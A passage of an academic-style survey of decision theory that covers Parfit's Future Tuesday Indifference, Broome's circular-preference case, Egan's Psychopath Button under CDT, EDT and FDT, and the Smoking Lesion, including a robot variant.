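Parfit uses "irrational" to mean only "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree. He sees nothing irrational in loving cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk, and he calls a wish to put parsley on the moon "an excellent whim". He also accepts that someone may choose the worse of two pains as a penance or to toughen himself. But he criticises caring less about an equally bad pain because it falls on the far side of an arbitrary line. One of his imaginary characters gives full weight to pain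 in the next twelve months and half weight to any later pain. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Another gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home but nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out.

A follower of Hume might try to exclude such desires by counting only those that would survive clear thinking and full information. Parfit objects that if "clear thinking" rules out the Tuesday preference by definition, the definition already assumes that the preference is irrational. If the claim is instead a prediction that clear thinkers would not have the preference, it may be false. Even if it is true, he thinks a complete theory of rationality should include an account of which desires are irrational, rather than rely on nobody having them.

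Another suggestion is that the man treats like cases differently, since Tuesdays differ from other days only by convention. The blog post *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010) tests this idea by imagining someone whose concern about pain depends on the phase of the moon. He minds pain fully at full moon, half as much at half-moon, and not at all at new moon. The phases of the moon are natural facts and he responds to them uniformly, but his preferences still seem crazy. They are also stable, because on any date he assigns ten units of pain a utility of −10, −5 or 0 depending only on the moon's phase when the pain occurs. He therefore satisfies the axioms throughout his life, and the hospital's pair of offers won't work on him.

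The philosopher Sharon Street defends an agent with stable preferences of this sort in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Street is a constructivist, and *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco 2018) describes the core of this view as the idea that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. So a constructivist has no outside standard by which to condemn an agent's commitments if they all fit together.

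*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical post, describes two versions of the case that Street distinguishes. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. His earlier self schemes to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the scheme, almost as if they were two opposed agents. In the other, an agent called Indy is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. He stays calm, like a Buddhist monk distancing himself from the heat of burning coals, so he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way. Street argues that Indy is not so obviously irrational once we picture him vividly.

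The post replies that Indy may just prefer to have his pains on days when they won't make him suffer, as most people would, rather than being indifferent to Tuesdays as such. It tests this with a choice between two sessions on a machine that controls everything he experiences. The Tuesday session would cause intense suffering and make him believe it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself from the pain. The Wednesday session would cause only moderate suffering. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering after all, and if he picks Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

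This is a good objection to using Indy's calm as evidence that Tuesday-indifference is harmless. But an Indy who picks Tuesday hasn't contradicted himself, and his utility function is as coherent as the moon-follower's. He is irrational only if some reasons don't depend on his commitments, which is what Parfit and Street disagree about.

### Maurice's holidays

A moderate Humean holds that reason can't condemn any single preference but can condemn preferences that conflict with each other, such as circular ones. Broome (1993) argues in *Can a Humean be moderate?* that this position is unstable. Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument and defends the Humean against it in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*.

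Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. No utility function fits circular preferences like these. Maurice explains that staying home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore counts "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" as different outcomes. We can give them utilities of 3 and 0, with Rome at 2 and mountaineering at 1, so that he always chooses the outcome with the higher utility.

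Sometimes it is clearly fair to describe options in more detail. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a host offers a guest two desserts and will eat whichever is left. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples he politely takes the small one. He cares about manners as well as fruit, so a description of his options that mentions only the fruit is incomplete.

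The difficulty Thoma noted is that this method always works. Given any three outcomes and any choices between them, even choices made by tossing a coin once for each pair, we can label each outcome with the alternative it was offered against. This gives six outcomes, each belonging to only one pair. If the chosen member of each pair has a utility of 1 and the other 0, every choice maximises utility. Broome calls this the emptiness problem because the ban on circular preferences no longer rules anything out. The method even works for the Tuesday man. If "a Tuesday operation, as seen on Monday" and "a Tuesday operation, as seen on Tuesday" are different outcomes, one utility function covers both days, though he is still $8 poorer.

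Broome offers two ways to restore some content. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could allow any distinction but require indifference between outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. If looking like a coward doesn't justify a preference, Maurice's two ways of staying home must have the same utility. That is impossible if he prefers one of them to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to the other. Both remedies imply that some preferences are irrational, which a Humean can't accept. Broome concludes that anyone who remains a Humean must allow any pattern of preferences among the options people might actually face.

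James Dreier replies by asking Maurice about a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and the kind of staying home where the alternative is Rome. If Maurice really cares about looking like a coward, he should prefer that kind of staying home, as its utility of 3 and mountaineering's utility of 1 imply. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't care what he was turning down, they are irrational. The axioms can then rule out some preferences while Maurice still decides what matters.

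Mamou objects that Dreier's question is the wrong one for some people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but her reason is that she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed home. She therefore divides Rome, rather than staying home, into two outcomes, and she may prefer mountaineering to staying home under any description. Dreier could respond by asking about every such distinction, but Mamou finds it implausible to require agents to work through so many impossible choices. A Humean can probably accept that requirement, since a standard of consistency can still rule out some preferences even if it is laborious to check.

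Mamou's own defence begins from Savage's requirement that the description of a decision leave out nothing relevant. Maurice can claim that three outcomes cover everything he cares about, or that he needs four, but he can't claim both. Under decision theory, his preferences are circular with three outcomes and consistent with four. Mamou thinks that choosing the right description requires a separate theory, which philosophers have yet to develop, and he admits that Hume's opponents could renew their attack there. His defence therefore moves Broome's question to the earlier step of describing the decision and leaves it unanswered.

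Buchak, citing Bermúdez, describes a problem with Broome's remedies. To decide whether two outcomes are different, we must already know whether it is rational to prefer one to the other. But we can't know that without a complete theory of rational preference, which the principle was supposed to help us complete.

### Which utility functions a theory can refuse

None of the formulas of CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT distinguishes a good reason for a utility from a bad one. All four theories therefore allow the utilities of Indy and the moon-follower as they are, and those of Parfit's man on each day taken separately. This neutrality is less informative than it sounds, because "any coherent utility function" excludes nobody until we settle which outcomes count as the same. If we settle this by what the agent cares about, the theory stays neutral, but we can criticise Maurice only by relying on his own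 account of what he cares about. Broome proposes that reason settles it, which would let us criticise Maurice whatever he tells us, but the theory would no longer be neutral between all ends.

A decision theory that excluded the Tuesday man would be less neutral between utility functions, but how much less depends on what else it treated as irrational. Parfit's prohibitions are narrow. He thinks that a person with no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational, so a theory that excluded the Tuesday man could still allow a thoroughly selfish agent. He leaves open a more demanding view, on which reason requires everyone to care about morality and the needs of others. Under a decision theory that included this requirement, selfish agents would be irrational whatever they chose.

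## The Psychopath Button: one agent with fixed values

Decision theories can also disagree about what someone should do when their preferences are easy to understand. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2007) describes Paul, who is deciding whether to press a button that would kill all psychopaths. Paul thinks the world would be much better without psychopaths, but he would far rather live alongside them than die. He is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

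Egan doesn't define "psychopath", and FDT's verdict depends on the definition. For CDT and EDT, it is enough that Paul either already is a psychopath or isn't, and that pressing the button can't make him one.

### Two scores for pressing

Suppose refraining has utility 0 for Paul, whether or not he is a psychopath. Pressing has utility 10 if he isn't one and −100 if he is. He initially thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath. Learning that he was going to press would raise this to 95%, and learning that he was going to refrain would lower it to 0.5%.

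CDT uses the 1% probability that Paul is a psychopath, because pressing has no effect on whether he is one. Under CDT, the expected utility of pressing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so he should press. EDT uses the 95% probability that he is a psychopath given that he presses, because it counts pressing as evidence. Under EDT, the expected utility of pressing is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, so he should refrain.

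Egan thinks it is plainly irrational for Paul to press the button. He had come to accept CDT because of cases like the Smoking Lesion, in which a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer, and EDT advises against smoking even though smoking itself does no harm. He now thinks both theories fail, and says he wishes he had another to offer.

His objection to CDT is about causes. When there are two options, he says, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. This principle allows taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who takes both and finds the opaque box empty would have left with nothing if she had taken only that box, so taking both was the better choice. Most people who press the button made the worse choice. By Paul's figures, 95% of them are psychopaths who would have lived if they had refrained. People who refrain may have regrets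 too, since 99.5% of them could have pressed safely. But pressing would have gained them only 9.45 on average, whereas the people who press lose an average of 94.5.

Egan also imagines an infallible oracle who predicts that a rabid dog will bite you. The sensible response is to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Poisoning the neighbours' dogs is pointless, because you already know that any attempt to avoid the bite will fail. But CDT could still recommend poisoning them if you were confident, before settling on a plan, that it would work. Egan thinks CDT makes the same mistake with Paul, because it ignores what he would learn about his chances by pressing.

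### How Paul's reasoning changes his evidence

Paul's choice is an example of decision instability, in which leaning towards either option makes the other look better. In the classic example, from Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death says he will come for him tomorrow, and the man knows that Death's appointment book, written weeks ago, almost always lists the right city. If the man decides to flee to Aleppo, he has reason to think the book lists Aleppo, so he should stay. If he decides to stay, he has reason to think it lists Damascus, so he should flee.

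Skyrms developed a way to model this kind of reasoning in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), and the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later used it to defend versions of CDT. Solomon (2025) explains in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* that a rational agent shouldn't settle on an act while it can get relevant information without giving anything up, and that it can get such information by noticing which way it is leaning. So the agent calculates the expected utility of each option and becomes more confident that it will choose the better one. It then revises its beliefs about the world to match, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

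For Paul, let c be his credence (his degree of belief) that he will press. His credence that he is a psychopath is then

q = 0.95c + 0.005(1 − c)

and CDT scores pressing at 10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q. The table follows the score as c rises.

| Credence that he will press | Credence that he is a psychopath | CDT's score for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 9.45 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 8.9 |
| 5% | 5.2% | 4.3 |
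| 9.1% (1/11) | 9.1% (1/11) | 0 |
| 50% | 47.8% | −42.5 |
| 100% | 95% | −94.5 |

Paul starts on the second row, because a 1% credence that he is a psychopath implies only about a 0.5% credence that he will press. Pressing looks good, so he leans towards it, which raises his credence that he is a psychopath. If he revises his beliefs in small enough steps, he stops when that credence reaches 1/11, where pressing and refraining both score 0. (With these figures, his credence that he will press is also 1/11, by coincidence.) If he were certain that he would press, CDT would give pressing the same score as EDT does, −94.5.

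Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, uses this process to answer Egan. He discusses a companion case of Egan's, the Murder Lesion. Mary is a good shot and is thinking of shooting her rival, but most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that also ruins their aim. CDT endorses shooting while Mary is confident that she doesn't have the lesion. Once she finds herself preferring to shoot, she should suspect that she has it, and CDT then endorses holding fire. Armendt thinks each endorsement is right for Mary's beliefs at the time, and that Egan applies the earlier one after her beliefs have changed. He thinks the feeling that shooting is irrational comes from taking the first step of the deliberation that CDT already calls for.

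Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, adds that Paul's starting beliefs are suspicious. If pressing were the rational choice and Paul knew that he was rational, he would expect to press, so he couldn't be confident that he wasn't a psychopath. He can start with a 1% credence that he is one only if he is nearly certain that he won't do what CDT recommends. Schwarz doubts that the norms of ideal rationality apply straightforwardly to someone who believes he is irrational.

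This defence works only for agents who can observe their own leanings. Schwarz grants that we might imagine an agent who learns what it will do only by watching itself act. Such an agent would still have its original beliefs when it acted, so under CDT it would press the button. Schwarz thinks real people aren't like this, and that ideally rational agents probably aren't either.

### What a 9% credence tells Paul to do

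At the balance point, the two options are tied, so CDT gives Paul no reason to prefer either. Solomon describes two ways to understand the 9%. It might be only Paul's forecast of what he will do, in which case he may pick either option, or it might be a mixed strategy in which he presses the button with 9% probability. Schwarz prefers to say that the rational response is a state of indecision, from which some process below conscious reasoning selects the act.

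Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, asks how Paul can be fairly confident that he will refrain if he is perfectly indifferent between pressing and refraining. Paul seems to have given up control over what he does. Schwarz replies that a hungry donkey between two equally good stacks of hay can resolve to eat the left-hand stack, and then be confident that it will, while still liking both equally. That answers the general puzzle, but Paul's case is harder. The donkey can resolve on either stack, whereas if Paul firmly resolves to refrain, pressing becomes worth 9.45 and he has a reason to change his mind. Schwarz accepts that Paul's control is reduced, and says that Paul fully controls his state of indecision but only influences the probability of each act.

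The deliberative version of CDT also doesn't give the verdict Egan wanted. It makes Paul unlikely to press, but it doesn't make pressing irrational. By Paul's own figures, anyone who ends up pressing from this state is still 95% likely to be a psychopath. Paul has a 1/11 chance of pressing, and pressing has an average result of −94.5, so his state of indecision has an expected value of about −8.6. He would expect to do better if he could make himself refrain. CDT doesn't treat this as a defect in the state of indecision, because it never counts an act as worse for being bad news about the agent. Anyone who is sure that Paul must not press at all will still want a different theory.

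### Whether someone who takes both boxes must also press

Other philosophers have defended pressing the button. In the preprint *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that Egan's examples add nothing to whatever case already exists against CDT, so if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Paul's example doesn't either. In *Push the Button*, Ahmed (2012) supports this by arguing that anyone who accepts the intuition about Paul must give up the transitivity of preference in another case. Transitivity is the rule that someone who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c.

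Schwarz describes the version of the argument in Ahmed's later book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. That version compares three choices, which we can work through using Paul's utilities and a fee of 1.

- Paul can press button A, which is Egan's button, or do nothing.
- Paul can press button B or do nothing. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it costs the fee and is no evidence that he is one.
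- Paul must press either A or B. Pressing A is again evidence that he is a psychopath, and pressing B isn't.

Pressing B is worth 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 101 = 7.9, and both theories recommend it over pressing nothing. The choice between A and B is a form of Newcomb's problem. The psychopaths die either way, and A saves the fee whether or not Paul is one of them, so CDT recommends A. But if A is better than B, and B is better than pressing nothing, then A is better than pressing nothing. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem therefore seems committed to pressing Egan's button.

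Schwarz thinks the argument fails because the value of pressing A depends on the other options. If Paul follows CDT and must press A or B, he becomes confident that he will press A, and therefore that he is a psychopath. A then scores −94.5 and B scores −95.5, so A is better by the amount of the fee. When he must choose between B and doing nothing, Paul thinks he is probably not a psychopath, and B scores 7.9. Ahmed can't chain the two comparisons because they rest on different beliefs. If all three options are available, Paul ends up undecided between A and doing nothing, with a 1/11 credence that he will press A, and he rejects B because he would pay the fee for no benefit.

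This reply defends the deliberative version of CDT. Defenders of CDT who evaluate every option using Paul's original 1% credence can't use the reply, because that credence stays the same across all three choices and so the chain holds. They must agree with Ahmed that Paul should press.

Williamson (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, accepts CDT's advice to press. He argues that philosophers have put too much weight on untutored intuition about Egan's cases, that the other arguments against pressing are flawed, and that whatever justifies CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem also justifies it here. But taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, while pressing is better only if Paul isn't a psychopath. A CDT agent who grows confident that she will take both boxes also sees no reason to change her mind, whereas Paul does see one as he grows confident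 that he will press. So a defender of pressing needs to explain why Paul should act on the beliefs he had before he started leaning towards it, and the comparison with Newcomb's problem doesn't explain this.

*Egan and Agents* instead repairs EDT. It proposes a test to identify cases in which EDT's conditional probabilities would mislead the agent. In those cases, which include Newcomb's problem, the agent calculates as if its choice did not affect the probability of any state of the world. In all other cases, the agent follows standard EDT.

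### How far caution explains the intuition

Solomon suggests that people who think Paul shouldn't press may be responding to the risk. He applies a causal form of Buchak's risk-weighted theory to a version of the example in which pressing gains 100 or loses 1,000, and Paul starts with a 5% credence that he is a psychopath. Under ordinary CDT, pressing has an expected value of 45. With the risk function r(p) = p², its value is −1,000 + 0.95² × 1,100 = −7.25, so Paul refrains. Solomon also assumes that Paul's credence would still be 5% after deciding to refrain, so Paul would not want to change his mind.

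Solomon's gain and loss are in the same ratio as ours, so the result depends on the 5%. With our 1%, the same cautious Paul scores pressing at −100 + 0.99² × 110 = 7.8 and presses. If he deliberates, he stops at about a 4% credence that he will press, rather than 9%. To make him refrain at 1%, we would need something like r(p) = p¹⁰. An agent that cautious would value an even chance of 100 or nothing at only 0.1. Few people are that cautious, so if people still think Paul shouldn't press at 1%, caution is unlikely to be the whole reason.

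Solomon claims only that risk aversion plays some part, and notes that it can't help with Death in Damascus, where both cities carry the same risk. Defenders of CDT can either adopt a risk-averse CDT or say that risk aversion about utility is irrational and dismiss the intuition about Paul as a symptom of it. Either way, he argues, any plausible theory must allow pressing at some level of confidence, since otherwise nobody could ever take a small risk of death for the sake of something good.

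### Agents who want something else

So far we have compared theories using Paul's fixed utilities. We can now vary the utilities and keep the probabilities the same. Let g be what an agent gains by pressing if he isn't a psychopath, and L what he loses by pressing if he is, with refraining still at 0. CDT with the original beliefs recommends pressing when 0.99g > 0.01L, or g/L > 1/99. EDT recommends pressing when 0.05g > 0.95L, or g/L > 19. Only the ratio matters, since the unit of utility is arbitrary.

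Paul's ratio is 0.1, which is between the thresholds of 1/99 and 19. The theories give opposite advice to agents whose ratios are in this range and agree on what all other agents should do. The next table compares four agents and includes the deliberative version of CDT, which leaves an agent undecided when g/L is between 1/199 and 19.

| Gain and loss | CDT on original beliefs | CDT after deliberation | EDT |
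|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1,000 | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |
| 10 and 100 (Paul) | Press | Undecided, 9% credence in pressing | Refrain |
| 100 and 100 | Press | Undecided, 52% credence in pressing | Refrain |
| 3,000 and 100 | Press | Press | Press |

The agent in the top row cares about little except his own survival, and under every theory he should not press the button. The agent in the bottom row is a zealot who values a world without psychopaths thirty times as much as his own life. Under every theory he should press it, even though he expects to die. So no theory's recommendation here is neutral between different values.

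The thresholds are the odds that the agent is a psychopath, before he has any evidence about his choice (1 to 99) and given that he presses (19 to 1). If pressing were no evidence of psychopathy, these odds would be the same and the theories would always agree. If pressing proved that the agent was a psychopath, EDT would recommend against pressing for anyone who wanted to live, however large the gain. Risk aversion also changes the thresholds. With r(p) = p², CDT applied to the original beliefs recommends pressing only when g/L is above about 1/49.

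Egan recognises that the verdict depends on the payoffs, since it can be worth doing something that will probably turn out badly if the unlikely good outcome is good enough. He also reports that some people don't find it clearly irrational for Mary to shoot, though nearly everyone thinks Paul shouldn't press. In his sample figures for Mary, a hit is worth 10 and a miss −10, so she has as much to gain as to lose. Paul could lose far more than he could gain, which may partly explain why people judge the two cases differently.

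The utilities also matter to an agent who isn't sure which decision theory is right. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that accounting for this uncertainty can make sense of people's apparently conflicting intuitions about the Smoking Lesion and the Psychopath Button. A simple method is to weight each theory's score by one's confidence in it. Paul would then press only if he were more than 91% confident in CDT, because EDT's −94.5 is much further from zero than CDT's 8.9. For the agent with 100 to gain and 100 to lose, the scores are −90 and 98, and 48% confidence would be enough. This method assumes that scores from different theories are on a common scale, which needs a defence.

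Reversing Paul's utilities reverses the advice and also removes the instability. Suppose that a different button gives every psychopath 100 and takes 10 from everyone else, with the probabilities unchanged. CDT, using the original beliefs, now scores pressing at −8.9 and recommends refraining, while EDT scores it at 94.5 and recommends pressing. If the agent leans towards refraining, he grows more confident that he isn't a psychopath, and refraining looks better still. If he becomes confident that he will press, he expects to gain, and pressing looks better still. Both decisions are therefore stable, and an agent who starts with a 1% credence that he is a psychopath will end up refraining.

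Schwarz says it is unclear what CDT should recommend when there are several stable end points. Perhaps all of them are rational, or only those an agent could reach by deliberating, or only the best by some measure. He prefers the last answer. If end points are ranked by how well the agent expects to do after deciding, pressing is the best one, and CDT agrees with EDT about the new button.

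## The Psychopath Button and the Smoking Lesion when the hidden trait is a difference in values

So far we have varied Paul's utilities without changing the probabilities that he is a psychopath. That isn't always legitimate, because if psychopaths are people who want different things from everyone else, changing what Paul wants can change how likely he is to be one.

Several things could explain why only a psychopath would press the button. Psychopathy might just be a disposition to do things like pressing it. It might be a fault that damages people's reasoning or makes them act without reasoning. Or psychopaths might reason as well as anyone but have a different utility function.

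These explanations affect q, the probability that Paul should give to being a psychopath. His utilities are 10 for pressing safely and −100 for dying, so he should press when q is below 1/11 and refrain when it is above.

### Psychopathy as a disposition to act

Soares and Levinstein apply FDT to the button by assuming that what someone would do in real and hypothetical situations determines whether they are a psychopath. An FDT agent's decision algorithm determines what it would do, so the algorithm's output affects both whether the agent presses and whether it is a psychopath. If Paul supposes his algorithm returns "press", he must also suppose he is probably a psychopath. With q at 95%, pressing scores −94.5, so he refrains.

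EDT gives pressing the same score, so here EDT and FDT agree whatever an agent's utilities are. But FDT doesn't count every correlation that EDT counts. Soares and Levinstein imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes, because its eyes would be blue whatever its algorithm returned. Similarly, if psychopathy were a gene that didn't depend on the algorithm's output, Paul would leave q at its original 1% and press.

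Soares and Levinstein accept that people are born psychopaths or non-psychopaths and that pressing the button can't cause anyone to change. But if being a psychopath consists in how someone would act, a person who wouldn't press isn't a psychopath. A CDT agent instead treats being a psychopath as a fixed fact about the world.

One objection is that psychopathy involves many dispositions, and pressing this button is only one of them. Under FDT, Paul should refrain only if supposing that he presses raises q above 1/11. Soares and Levinstein could reply that an algorithm that returned "press" here would return similarly ruthless answers elsewhere. But whether it would depends on why it returned "press". Someone who presses after carefully weighing everybody's interests might do nothing else that a psychopath would do.

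Another objection is that if everyone who would press counts as a psychopath, the button kills all of them, including people who will never see it. When Paul supposes that FDT recommends pressing, he must count among the dead everyone who shares his reasoning, beliefs and desires. If decent people who reason well would press, his belief that the world would be better without psychopaths looks mistaken. If decent people wouldn't press, he can keep that belief, but he can't safely act on it. He should refrain in both cases, so the objection challenges Paul's reason for wanting to press more than it challenges FDT's verdict.

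### A fault that bypasses reasoning

If psychopathy damages someone's reasoning badly enough, he can't work out what a decision theory recommends, or can't follow the recommendation once he has, so there is little point in asking what he should choose. The more interesting possibility is that psychopathy leaves his reasoning intact but sometimes overrides it. Soares and Levinstein mention this as another way to model the Psychopath Button.

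Paul's original probabilities imply that out of 100,000 people, 1,000 are psychopaths and about 529 would press, of whom 503 are psychopaths. Suppose all 529 press on impulse and everyone else does whatever they decide. If Paul knows he is in control of his choice, he must be one of the other 99,471 people, of whom 497 are psychopaths. His q is therefore 0.5% whatever he decides, and pressing is worth 9.45. According to CDT, EDT and FDT, he should press. Even if every previous presser had been a psychopath, this wouldn't count against pressing, provided they acted on impulse and Paul is acting on his reasoning.

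If he can't tell whether an impulse is controlling him, the theories again give different answers. Under EDT, pressing is still evidence that he is a psychopath who has lost control, so he should refrain. Under FDT, he should press, because his algorithm's output makes a difference only when he is in control.

But if everyone in control shares Paul's utilities and follows this advice, all 100,000 people press, and only 1% of them are psychopaths. So the claim that only a psychopath would press can be true only if most people who could follow the advice either don't follow it or don't share Paul's utilities.

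### When psychopaths want different things

People who say that only a psychopath would press such a button usually mean that anyone else would be too horrified by the killing, so psychopathy here is a difference in values. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* includes, among problems that resemble Newcomb's, cases in which an agent's goals correlate with other facts about the agent. But such a correlation can make decision theories disagree only if the agent doesn't already know its goals.

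To see why, suppose that everyone follows the same theory without making mistakes and knows their own utilities. Suppose also that having a certain kind of utility function is what makes someone a psychopath. Then:

1. Someone who isn't a psychopath knows this from knowing what he wants, so his q is 0.
2. If he shares Paul's wish for a world without psychopaths, pressing is worth 10 to him. CDT, EDT and FDT all tell him to press.
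3. A psychopath also knows what he is, so his q is 1. Pressing is worth −100 to him, and all three theories tell him to refrain.
4. Everyone who presses is therefore a non-psychopath, which contradicts the claim that only a psychopath would press.

If non-psychopaths would refuse because they abhor killing, then pressing isn't worth 10 to them. For example, they might value a world without psychopaths at 10 but assign −50 to having killed so many people. Pressing is then worth −40 to them, so they refrain under every theory. They therefore don't share Paul's preference for pressing when it is safe. If only psychopaths have that preference, Paul can tell from having it that he is one. His q is then 1, and he should refrain under all three theories.

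The assumption of self-knowledge is enough to settle what Paul should do, because once he knows which kind of person he is, he can ignore statistics about everyone else who has pressed the button. The assumption that everyone follows the same theory shows that those statistics couldn't arise, although they could if many people instead acted on impulse or misjudged their own values.

Egan's example therefore works only if Paul is unsure of his own values or something other than his decision theory influences what he does. Paul could plausibly be unsure of his values, since many people have never had to find out how they would feel about killing. But this uncertainty makes the example harder to describe, because Paul's calculation uses the utilities 10 and −100. If he knows that these numbers are right for him, he knows everything about his values that bears on the button. He may still not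 know whether he is a psychopath, since the condition might also involve values that have nothing to do with the button. But anyone with his beliefs, his utilities for these outcomes and his decision theory would make the same choice, so he would learn nothing new about his condition from his choice.

### The Smoking Lesion and the tickle defence

Philosophers have used the same reasoning to defend EDT in the Smoking Lesion. A lesion causes cancer and makes people want to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, and they all get cancer while nobody else does. Of the people with the lesion, 80% smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Smoking adds 10 to a smoker's utility, and cancer subtracts 100.

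Out of every 100 people, 24 smoke, and 16 of those have the lesion. Only 4 of the 76 non-smokers have it. Someone who treats smoking as evidence and knows nothing else gives smoking a score of 10 − (2/3) × 100 = −56.7 and abstaining a score of about −5.3, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking adds 10 and doesn't change the chance of cancer.

The philosopher Ellery Eells, who developed the best-known version of this defence in the 1980s, argued that EDT also recommends smoking once we consider how the lesion works. It makes people smoke by making them want to. Suppose that everyone who feels this desire smokes and nobody else does. An agent that feels the desire, which philosophers call the "tickle", already knows that it has a two-thirds chance of having the lesion. The desire "screens off" the act, meaning that smoking or abstaining gives the agent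 no further evidence about the lesion. EDT therefore scores abstaining at −66.7 and smoking at −56.7, and recommends smoking.

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists the main ideas behind a defence of this kind. A rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, and the agent knows this. It is also aware enough of its beliefs, desires and deliberation, perhaps by watching itself deliberate. Its choices need not perfectly determine its acts. If a lesion acts on the body after the agent has chosen, the act could still be evidence of the lesion even though the choice isn't.

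The defence is harder to extend to Newcomb's problem. Nearly everyone who faces the boxes wants money, so an agent who notices that desire learns almost nothing about what the predictor expected. The agent would also have to learn something from its own deliberation. If this information screened off the choice from the prediction, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. Some philosophers have used models of deliberation to argue that the defence fails. Huttegger replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that it works for some deliberative processes, though he calls his proposal modest. Anyone who prefers EDT because it recommends taking one box has reason to be wary of the defence.

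Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends Huttegger's approach to cases of decision instability. She shows that, on a plausible account of what the tickle is, the approach can't give a resolute answer in these cases. The Psychopath Button is one of them, so an EDT agent that learned from its own deliberation might also lose its firm reason to refrain from pressing.

### Robots that don't know their own utilities

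Soares and Levinstein avoid using the Smoking Lesion to argue against EDT, partly because the case requires an agent to be unsure of its own desires. Abram Demski builds this uncertainty into the case in his post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. He thinks the classic version is ill-posed for a population of EDT agents. If they all refuse to smoke, those with the lesion don't smoke more often than the others, so the correlation that was supposed to deter them from smoking doesn't exist.

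Demski replaces the people with robots. One part of each robot holds its beliefs about the world, but doesn't know the robot's utility function and can't observe its calculations. Another part combines those beliefs with the utility function to choose an act. The robot therefore acts on its utilities without correct beliefs about them, and can learn about them only from what it does. Demski admits that this is a bad design, but thinks it reasonably models one way people are ignorant of their own values.

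Half of the robots love smoking and the other half slightly dislike paying for it. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and will destroy every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. The robots know this, but they can't see the list. Their utilities are as follows.

| Robot | Smokes and is destroyed | Smokes and survives | Abstains and is destroyed | Abstains and survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
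| Smoke-lover | −90 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

A smoke-lover that follows CDT assigns a 50% probability to being destroyed whether or not it smokes. Smoking has an expected utility of −40 and abstaining has −50, so it smokes.

For EDT, the answer depends on what the other robots do. Suppose every robot has a tiny chance of smoking at random. If robots smoked only by chance, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and smoke-lovers would choose to smoke. But if all the smoke-lovers smoked and the others almost never did, smoking would be strong evidence of being on the hunter's list, and smoke-lovers would abstain. The equilibrium lies between these two cases. A commenter on the post calculates that, with equal numbers of each type, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others, so a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover.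 A smoke-lover then scores smoking at 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50, the same as abstaining.

Almost all the smoke-lovers therefore give up smoking, and the hunter destroys them anyway. By its own utility function, a smoke-lover does about 10 worse under EDT than under CDT. The other robots do equally well under either theory because they almost never smoke, so EDT is worse only for robots with the smoke-lovers' utility function. Demski adds that choosing a policy at the start doesn't help, because the robots already begin without knowing their utilities.

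The result is less extreme when smoke-lovers are very common. By the reader's formula, if 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, about 53% of the smoke-lovers smoke, because abstaining no longer gives them much hope of being safe.

Another reader objects that the EDT robots' calculation is inconsistent. When a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it isn't one, it still values smoking at 10. If it used the other type's utilities for that possibility, both types would make the same calculation and so do the same thing. Smoking would then be no evidence of type, and its expected utility would be 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5, against −50 for abstaining. All the robots would smoke, including those that slightly dislike it. Using the other type's utilities makes the calculation consistent, but it requires a common scale for the two types' utilities, which neither type's preferences provide.

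The same reader describes a case in which smoke-lovers do worse under CDT than under EDT, while the other robots again do equally well under both. The hunter still destroys only smoke-lovers, but nobody minds being destroyed. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 if the hunter is going to destroy it and −90 if it survives, because it would later become very ill. The other robots value smoking at −100, and everyone values abstaining at 0. A CDT smoke-lover scores smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would ever choose to smoke, so it expects to be destroyed and gain 10 if it smokes. It therefore smokes and receives the 10.

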